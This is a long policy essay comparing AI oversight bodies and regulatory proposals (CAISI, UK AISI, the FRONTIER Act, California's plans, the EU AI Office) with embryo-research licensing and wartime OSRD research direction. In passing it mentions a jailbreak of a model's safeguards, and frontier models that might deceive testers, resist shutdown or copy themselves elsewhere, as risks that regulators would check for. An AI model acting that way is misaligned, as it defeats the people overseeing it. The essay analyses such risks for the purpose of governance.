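CAISI and UK AISI do similar work with very different resources. The table uses UK AISI's own figures and Transformer's figures for CAISI.

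| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | About $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Computing | No public figure | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources |
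| Legal position | No law defines its role, and it relies on voluntary agreements | No direct regulatory powers, and it relies on voluntary cooperation |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

The last row probably understates CAISI's abilities. Labs write their own system cards and choose what to include, and American labs have no reason to mention CAISI's tests of foreign models. Since the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, outsiders have had little besides these cards to rely on.

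UK AISI also pays for research. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which it runs with partners, had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects to fund.

### UK AISI moves to the centre of government

UK AISI began as a taskforce that the British government set up in April 2023. It became an institute that November, after an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up that department in July 2026. The government announced in its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that responsibility for UK AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government.

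A press release two days later, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet as the exact destination. The same office houses a new AI Taskforce. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, and the AI minister, who leads the Taskforce, attends Cabinet.

The Taskforce's job is to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity". UK AISI is now closer to the prime minister, but also closer to officials whose success depends on wider use of AI. It has no dual mandate itself, but the office it sits in now does. If its testers found a serious fault in a model that the Taskforce wanted hospitals to use, the same ministers would hear from both the testers and the Taskforce.

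### The text of Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, the American government created a separate route for early testing, with the NSA in the lead. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design the route.

They first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted on the design.

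Labs can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If it does, they can offer the government early access for up to 30 days. The lab and the government together choose the "other trusted partners" who receive the model next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners may get the model well before the public does.

Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorises the government to require a licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A lab that volunteers a model therefore has no guarantee that the government won't use some other power to restrict it.

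The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that companies may come to feel they have to join the voluntary system, because those that stay out may face informal pressure. Because the criteria are classified, the public can't comment on them, and a lab may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. The Congressional Research Service worries instead that major developers may decline to take part, or that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Either could happen, since a large lab with government contracts may find it hard to refuse while a smaller one stays away.

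The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, so the government would not get an early look at it under this part of the order.

### The White House Accord and the Clayton task force

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

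Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to keep them from breaking into other computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of the company's board reads both sets of findings and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

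The outside auditor's job resembles CAISI's, but the government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the accord prescribes no common way of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. For now nobody can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, even though the company has a testing agreement with CAISI.

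Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would answer to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel office. Trump gave it a dual mandate to keep America ahead in AI while protecting the public.

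The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, though it may take longer if necessary or pass the work to a permanent agency. Officials expect it to leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It will examine how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements the government can make under existing legal authority. Clayton has already indicated his priority, warning that "the risk of not being first is high".

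*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The deadline therefore falls in mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a review from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The review will cover cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models. The investor David Sacks co-chairs the council and takes part in the task force as an outsider, so he will be among both those giving the advice and those receiving it.

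Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was still unclear what authority the role would carry and whether it included writing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, MeriTalk reported. A task force that can only make recommendations, advised by a council with the same limit, could produce a good report without changing anything a lab does.

### Whether anyone has to listen

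Warner's complaint applies to every body that only advises. If UK AISI finds that a model can help an amateur break into a bank, the lab can still release the model on schedule, and a minister can ignore the finding. Critics think advice is least likely to be followed when it matters most, because a serious warning is likely to be expensive to follow.

Defenders reply that influence depends more on competence and closeness to power than on legal authority. UK AISI is their best evidence. It has no more power over labs than CAISI, yet it contributes to other agencies' regulatory work and collaborates with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, kept that job when she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, and the new role gave her a direct line to the prime minister, according to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the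 Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Her team could therefore warn the prime minister without going through several layers of officials.

CAISI weakens the reply, at least on competence. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Yet CAISI has had little say over the administration's largest decisions about AI. Closeness to power seems to matter more than expertise, although UK AISI also has far more money and staff, and a comparison of two bodies can't separate these causes. Closeness is also easy to lose, because a prime minister can choose a new adviser at any time.

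A permanent legal basis would make an advisory body harder to push aside. An American draft proposal, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST. CAISI would then license and oversee independent organisations that audit models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, which would solve the problem of access, but they could still reject the auditor's recommendations.

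An advisory body's competence and closeness to ministers give a lab little reason to accept very expensive advice. Labs have good reason to fix a security hole that government testers found free of charge. Postponing a profitable model for three months is a much larger request, and a lab might agree mainly because it feared what ministers would do if it refused. The adviser would then be relying on someone else in government having the power to compel the lab.

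## The case for a power to stop research without a power to steer it

Before the Commerce Department blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, senior American officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the two models itself. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning a way round its safeguards. Earlier in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let governments block dangerous models. There was no such law yet, and he turned down the request, arguing that one narrow weakness did not justify pulling the models. When the department imposed export controls, Anthropic took both models offline worldwide because it could not block only foreign users (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

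Supporters of a stopping power think it avoids the weaknesses of both direction and advice. A planner has to compare each possible line of research with all the others, which Polanyi thought nobody could do. An official who can only refuse just has to decide whether one project is too dangerous to go ahead on the terms its researchers offer. A mistaken refusal usually blocks one project rather than misdirecting a whole field, as a mistaken plan can. Unlike an adviser, the official doesn't depend on the lab's goodwill.

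Amodei makes a version of this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He grants that regulators often know too little to weigh complicated costs and benefits, a problem he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. For these reasons, his company at first supported only laws requiring labs to disclose their safety practices. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules on four of them: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

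### Britain's licences for embryo research

Britain has run a system of this kind for human embryo research since 1991. In vitro fertilisation, which produced its first baby in 1978, gave scientists living human embryos to study. Some people thought research on these embryos could lead to treatments for infertility and inherited disease, while others thought it was close to killing. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend what the law should allow.

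The 1984 Warnock report recommended that licensed scientists be free to study embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. The report proposed a licensing authority set up by law and criminal penalties for anyone who did such research without a licence. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all embryo research.

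Parliament took six years to act. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It had lay members, visited clinics and checked research proposals against guidelines that included the 14-day limit. Scientists could legally ignore it, but few people in the field could safely dismiss its opinion, because the Council awarded public research grants and the Royal College set professional standards.

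Embryo research nearly became illegal during this period. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have ended it, and the bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. In April 1990, they voted by 364 to 193 to let the research continue. Scientists had campaigned hard between the two votes, and days before the second, a London team had reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease. Voluntary licensing may also have reassured some MPs, but its effect is hard to separate from these other influences.

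The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Each research licence covers one project, under one named supervisor, for no more than three years, and the applicant has to pass several tests to get it.

- The work must seem to the Authority necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the law. The original list covered infertility, congenital disease, miscarriage, contraception and the detection of genetic faults.
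- The research must need human embryos, so an applicant who could answer the question with mouse embryos should fail.
- Nobody may keep an embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, or use a research embryo to start a pregnancy. The Authority has no discretion to waive these limits.
- The people whose eggs and sperm produced the embryos must have agreed to the research.

The Authority also inspects laboratories and sends applications to outside scientists for review. A rejected applicant can ask an independent appeals committee to decide the application afresh, and can then go to the High Court on a point of law.

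In 2016 the Authority allowed Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, to edit genes in human embryos to learn which ones an embryo needs in its first week. It required an ethics committee to approve the work before she began, but it did not have to choose which gene she studied or predict the result. In 2017 her team reported that human embryos without a gene called OCT4 fail to develop properly, and that the gene does a somewhat different job in mice.

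The 1990 Act changed who had to submit to review more than it changed the review itself. It kept the voluntary scheme's 14-day limit and case-by-case examination, but it also applied to people who wanted no grant and did not care about the Royal College's opinion. It gave applicants a right of appeal and moved the choice of acceptable purposes from the profession to Parliament. CAISI's agreements with the labs resemble the voluntary stage, except that CAISI has no control over the labs' income.

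The precedent is less encouraging for AI for two reasons. First, the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists for three decades, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive that long in the lab. Teams in Britain and the United States came close only in 2016. A limit that slowed frontier AI would cost the labs money from the first day. Second, in 2024 the Authority recommended moving the limit to 28 days.

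The Act's definitions also became outdated. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the law. Parliament passed a ban on cloned babies within weeks, and higher courts later put cloned embryos back under the Authority's control. This gap appeared eleven years after the Act passed. A similar gap could appear much sooner in an AI law that defines its subject by today's training methods.

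### The American proposals of 2026

The main American proposals would all let labs start frontier research without a license, whereas the embryo law's basic rule forbids research until a body has licensed it. They differ in the powers they would give the state once work has begun. The table compares six of the proposals.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | Power over releases | Power over training and internal use |
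|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI before release, and private auditors each year | CAISI cannot block a release, and a lab may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline | Labs evaluate and report progress towards self-improving AI |
| Draft Great American AI Act (June) | Private auditors with a licence from CAISI | Fines of up to $1 million a day, and court injunctions for violations | Labs must publish rules for internal use, and auditors check compliance |
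| Anthropic's framework (June) | Independent evaluators | Government can block or deter a release that risks catastrophe | The blocking power covers deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private verifiers with a government licence, for the largest labs | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model if catastrophe is imminent | The same emergency power covers development and internal use |
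| Amodei's second essay on pacing (November) | Independent auditors, and evaluators inside the labs | Government can block a release | Government can block training, and a new model must wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next |
| California's recommendations (November) | Evaluators with a state licence | Binding safety standards and emergency shutdown orders | State can cap the computing power that labs give to AI-run AI research |

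OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory but would not require labs to act on the results. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the test would bind a lab only if CAISI had enough staff to finish it on time. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could do this immediately, while the tests meant to replace those laws might take years to develop, leaving a period with neither. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, they proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and wanted labs to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold.

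Anthropic's framework, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, includes a real power to refuse releases. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. In November, Amodei extended the idea from releases to training in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which VandeHei and Allen summarise. David Sacks called the plan an attempt at regulatory capture, on the grounds that large labs can afford the rules and start-ups can't.

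The draft Great American AI Act would have let CAISI revoke an auditor's licence for losing its independence or using obsolete methods, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI would have had more power over the auditors than over the models. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, and its safety provisions went into the separate FRONTIER Act, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

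The FRONTIER Act added the missing power to stop. Its July text would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on fresh findings. The lab could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost the lab $10 million a day.

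Trahan revised the bill in November to add self-improving AI as a new kind of catastrophic risk and to make the bill a minimum standard that states may exceed, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision also adds audits of self-improvement, but that Trahan's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

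Fathom, a non-profit that supports the bill, thinks the bill's strongest power would come too late, because it could be used only once a catastrophe is imminent. When the bill appeared in July, Fathom (2026) asked for ways to make labs fix weaknesses earlier. With an embryo licence, the regulator can ask for changes while the project is still a plan, and the applicant has a strong incentive to make them.

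California's recommendations come closest to this kind of power. The state's current law requires labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes this as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while officials check their claims. No state law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom's administration now wants the state to write such standards instead of the companies, and to require independent testing throughout training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

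Labs would have to prove that they met the standards. If they couldn't, a court could bar them from developing further models until they did, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The state could also license the evaluators and perhaps assign them to labs, so that labs couldn't pick friendly ones, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

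Under a California proposal that is not yet law, a shutdown order would take effect at once, and the lab could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift it once the danger passed. Wiblin expects companies to challenge the proposed law on grounds of free speech, due process and the state's reach beyond its borders. A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, although a two-thirds vote or a special session could make it take effect sooner.

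### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The EU AI Office already has the legal power to stop frontier models. If the documents it demands from a company don't settle its concerns, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk across the Union, the Office can ask for safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

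A scientific panel of independent experts can start this process with a formal warning, which the AI Act calls a "qualified alert". The panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or if it thinks a model belongs in the most strictly regulated class and its maker has not said so. The panel must give its reasons and the facts behind them. The Commission may then use its powers to compel but doesn't have to, so the panel's role is only advisory.

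The Office used the mildest of these powers in August 2026, when it sent binding requests for information. It could send them without an alert, so they do not show that the panel has raised one. The Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

These powers apply mainly to products. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The Office may therefore hear about a large training run before it ends, but it has no express power to forbid the run.

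### Judging research before its results exist

The HFEA guards against the misuse of embryos, and it can judge a project in advance because applicants state how many embryos they will use, for what purpose and for how long. The results of the experiment don't change those facts.

Much of the danger in frontier AI comes from what the finished model can do. A training plan shows how many chips a lab will use and for how long, but not whether the model will be able to break into a bank or deceive its testers. Khan notes that experts have no agreed way to measure self-improvement or loss of control even in a finished model. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later with the companies it tests.

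A regulator could still refuse a training run without relying on a forecast. It could ask whether thieves could copy the model's weights, whether the lab could contain a model that tried to escape, and whether anyone had tested the off switch. Wiblin reports that California would make evaluators check a lab's shutdown plan, including what would happen if a model resisted or copied itself elsewhere. These checks resemble an inspection of an embryo laboratory. They can show that a lab has taken precautions, but not that the precautions will be enough for a model that doesn't exist yet.

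The FRONTIER Act would require a much harder judgement. Its licensed verifiers would assess whether a lab's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), they would assess the lab's whole approach, with access to its records, and report to the lab and the Commerce Department every six months. Weighing all the benefits of a general-purpose model against a small chance of disaster takes the kind of knowledge that Hayek and Polanyi thought no central body could have. A power to stop research avoids this problem only if the law limits the judgement to specific dangers and leaves others to judge the benefits.

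Amodei's waiting period avoids part of the difficulty by delaying the decision until the model exists. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control. Anthropic already keeps a new frontier model out of most research on its successors for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Testers could then examine the model before it could help build a more powerful one. The delay would not help if the model was already dangerous inside the lab during those weeks.

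Any of these checks can also fail because the lab controls the paperwork. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a determined company could probably game any risk report that a law specified. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. He supports placing evaluators inside the labs, but says that labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

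### When refusing becomes steering

A regulator that can refuse a project can also say what it would approve. The embryo law does this openly by listing the purposes it allows. In the 1990s, none of those purposes covered using embryos to study a disease such as Parkinson's. Parliament added serious disease to the list in 2001, partly to allow research on stem cells. The law had therefore steered embryo research towards reproduction for a decade, even though the HFEA never proposed an experiment. Parliament had chosen that direction in public and could change it by a vote.

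The export controls of June 2026 show how a government can steer research even without rules. White House officials first said they would allow Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after two weeks of talks. By then Anthropic had built a safeguard against the jailbreak at issue, and it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standards for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The government had effectively chosen a research task for Anthropic's staff through a condition negotiated in private.

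Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved organisations, and OpenAI agreed, although it had planned a wider release. OpenAI had just watched officials take a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order. Lau and colleagues report that Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

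Officials have the most room to steer when the grounds for refusal are secret and changing, because a lab that can't tell what will cause a refusal has to guess what they would like. A short list of grounds, written reasons and an appeal all reduce that room. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains most of these protections. It would also make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophe. But a president could still describe the problem as something else, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, and turn to export controls again. Amodei's June essay asks for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though it leaves their design open. It is therefore unfair of Brivael Le Pogam, a video start-up founder whose complaint Freedom Bunker reports, to say that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and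 none on controlling the officials with the kill switch.

Exceptions can also steer research. Suppose a law barred labs from using new models to develop their successors for 90 days but allowed them to use the models for safety research immediately. Labs would probably do more safety research, because it would be the only permitted use for otherwise idle models. Many supporters of a stopping power would welcome this, and it partly answers the argument that only a directive body could move effort from capability to safety. But the exception gives up some of the neutrality that made a power to refuse attractive. Officials would have to decide what counts as safety research, and labs would have an incentive to label as much of their work as possible that way.

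### Releases, training runs and lines of research

A release is the easiest thing to stop because the model already exists for testers to examine and the lab has to announce it to sell it. Timing still matters, because a company can shut off a model that customers reach through its own computers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A ban on release also does not protect anyone from a model that escapes during internal tests, or from thieves who steal it before the regulator decides.

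Stopping a training run would prevent those dangers, but officials would have to act on much weaker evidence, and a mistake would do more harm. Amodei calls his own company's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese labs at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A halt that applied to every American lab would not help one of them overtake another, but it would not stop Chinese ones. A national power to stop training therefore raises some of the same worries about rivals as a national project to do the training.

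The largest training runs are fairly easy to find because few companies can afford them, but size is a rough guide to danger. The FRONTIER Act's limit is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's framework. The Act's July text lets officials raise the limit by rule, but a regulator would need to lower it if researchers found ways to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

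A line of research is harder still to stop, because it may begin as an idea that a few people discuss over lunch. California's proposal would therefore restrict computing power instead of ideas. Labs would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people. Some forecasters think this could begin as early as summer 2027. Wiblin considers the cap the most valuable part of the plan, but he worries that it will be dropped, because the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, left it out when he listed the parts he welcomed. Wiblin also warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that labs couldn't evade by relabelling their work.

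Britain controls embryo research in a similar way, through a material that every project needs. Embryos come mostly from fertility clinics, which the HFEA also licenses, and an embryo in a research laboratory has few other uses. But a chip in a data centre may be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to test a new training method in the afternoon. To enforce California's cap, an inspector would have to know which of these the chip was being used for.

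## When state direction of research has worked and when it has failed

Bernal thought a state could organise scientists to reach results they would not reach on their own, and Polanyi doubted it. In 1940, a year after Bernal published his book, the American government began testing the idea on a very large scale.

Until then, American scientists had mostly waited for the armed forces to ask for their advice. Congress had chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to answer the government's questions, and the academy added a National Research Council during the First World War. The Council was on the lowest rung of the ladder of powers because it could only comment on request. It had no budget of its own for military research and relied on officers to tell it what they needed. Officers who didn't follow the latest physics could hardly ask for a device they had never imagined, and between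 the wars they largely ignored the Council.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research foundation, wanted a body that could pay for research without waiting for a request. On 12 June 1940, as German armies advanced through France, he took a one-page proposal to President Roosevelt, who approved it in under fifteen minutes. The new National Defense Research Committee had eight members, including the presidents of Harvard and MIT, and drew on Roosevelt's emergency funds. Bush later called its creation "an end run" around the usual channels.

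The National Defense Research Committee could pay for research but not for the engineering that turns a prototype into a weapon, and it had no authority over military medicine. In June 1941 President Roosevelt therefore created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush directed and Congress funded. The original committee became its weapons arm, and a new Committee on Medical Research worked alongside it. Bush reported directly to the president and could start a project even if the army and navy didn't want it.

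### How OSRD chose and bought research

*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the US Office of Scientific Research and Development worked under its director, Vannevar Bush. Ideas for weapons research came from the agency's own scientists, the armed services or an allied government. Small groups of specialists turned them into proposals, each with a plan, a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The weapons committee voted on the proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He first asked whether a project would help to win the current war, which is why he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets. The medical committee instead invited proposals from laboratories, and panels of outside doctors gave each one a letter grade. This was the first large-scale use of peer review in medical research.

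OSRD hired others to do the research. Its staff surveyed the country's universities and companies and offered contracts to those that could start soonest with the fewest new people and buildings. A contract specified a problem and a due date for the final report, but not a method. Many contracts ran for about six months, and OSRD informally agreed to extend them if the work went well. Scientists often started weeks before anyone signed the contract. The government reimbursed contractors' costs, and it let many companies keep their patents after some had refused to sign on other terms.

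OSRD's staff monitored the work and decided which projects to extend or end, but the armed forces' judgment mattered most. Army and navy officers followed each project, and the forces tested promising devices in battle. Soldiers sometimes misused a device or drew the wrong conclusion from a test, so OSRD began sending scientists to the front with the equipment.

This was direction by contract, on rung 6, and resembled the planning Bernal had defended. Officials chose the problems and left the methods to researchers.

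OSRD spent $6.2 million in its first year (counting the original committee), $39.6 million in its second and $142.5 million in its third. It spent $536 million in total, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. Counts of its contracts range from 2,254 to more than 2,500. Ten states received about 90% of the money, and MIT received more than a fifth. By October 1941 the work had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that a few large companies and elite universities were getting most of the benefit. Bush and his colleagues had expected this complaint and accepted it so that the work could move quickly.

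### Radar, penicillin and malaria

Radar was OSRD's largest programme. Scientists already knew how to bounce radio waves off a distant object, but American sets could not produce waves that were both powerful and short enough to give a sharp picture. In 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, which could. OSRD's laboratory at MIT grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems. The armed forces had bought over $3 billion worth of radar by 1945. MIT later claimed that five years of work had advanced the field by twenty-five years. MIT had an interest in saying so, but the number of working sets is strong evidence that the programme succeeded.

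Penicillin was a more mixed success. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but by 1941 nobody could make enough of the drug to treat many patients. The medical committee organised research into making penicillin artificially, and officials directed this work most closely. Scientists promised results within months, but the research produced no drug in time for the war. The committee had more success helping with production. It persuaded reluctant companies to grow more of the natural drug, found them equipment and helped them share information without breaking competition law. By June 1945 the companies were making nearly 650 billion units a month, enough for roughly 650,000 patients.

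In the search for malaria drugs, OSRD supported research or tests on more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The best discovery, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a prewar German drug, after American tests had shown it to be safe. Some of the medical committee's trials used prisoners and patients in institutions, in ways that would not be permitted today.

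Undirected research would probably have eventually produced better radar, more penicillin, and chloroquine. The clearest contribution of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was to get results sooner by connecting laboratories with factories and soldiers.

### What happened after the money stopped

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, asked whether places that did OSRD research remained more inventive after the war. They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one field of technology in one county. For every cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research. In communications technology in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is, the share was 45.5%. They then followed patenting from 1930 to 1970 with an equation that amounts to this:

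log(patents) = βₜ × log(OSRD share) + a constant for the cluster + a constant for the year

The cluster constant removes lasting differences between places, and the year constant removes national rises and falls in patenting. The coefficient βₜ then measures how closely patenting in year t followed the OSRD share, compared with 1930.

Before 1940, clusters that would later have large and small shares of Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) patents grew at about the same rate, but they diverged after the war. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents a year by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By 1970, the clusters with the heaviest OSRD involvement were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with none.

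Gross and Sampat tested several explanations for the growth. They found that new companies started up and others moved in, so places that one company had dominated became more varied. Patents that cited OSRD inventions did not account for the growth, nor did patents by OSRD's own contractors, and the effect was similar whether or not the government kept funding research in a cluster after the war. Counties with OSRD patents relevant to a particular electrical industry had roughly 90% more jobs in that industry in 1980 than counties without them, but this is weaker evidence because Gross and Sampat had no pre-war employment data for comparison.

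The whole effect on patents came from the 5% of counties that had been the most inventive before the war. Because the method measures gaps between places, an inventor who moved from Ohio to Massachusetts would widen the gap without inventing anything more. Gross and Sampat therefore compared the United States with Britain and France. In the technologies where OSRD had been most active, American patenting grew over 50% more than patenting in the other two countries. This makes it less likely that the effect came only from inventors moving within the United States, although American military spending on electronics during the Cold War may explain some of the difference.

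American invention turned towards electronics and communications after the war and stayed there, which suggests the state had shaped at least applied science. Polanyi's claim was about pure science, and OSRD funded little of that, so this doesn't refute him. James Conant, Harvard's president and one of OSRD's leaders, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis.

### The Army's bomb project

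OSRD also began the work on the atomic bomb. Its leaders at first disagreed about whether to fund it at all, and asked a committee of physicists who weren't closely involved for advice. By May 1942 there were five possible ways to make the explosive material. Three separated a rare form of uranium and two made plutonium. Nobody knew which would work in a factory. The scientists in charge proposed starting pilot plants for all five before they had proved any of them.

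OSRD spent $19 million on this research and handed it to the Army on 1 May 1943. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's Manhattan Project, turned it into an effort to build and run factories. Bush had led a network of contractors who kept their own laboratories and methods. Groves's organisation was closer to rung 7, ownership, because the government owned its plants, though companies ran many of them. He also allowed most workers to know only what their own task required.

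The Manhattan Project was also much larger than OSRD. A once-secret personnel report described by Nuclear Secrecy (2013), a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, shows that the project had 125,310 people at work at its peak, 22 months after the bomb had been little more than a theory. OSRD never had more than about 1,500 staff of its own. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Army was spending $100 million a month by mid-1944. At that rate, it would spend more in six months than OSRD did in its whole existence.

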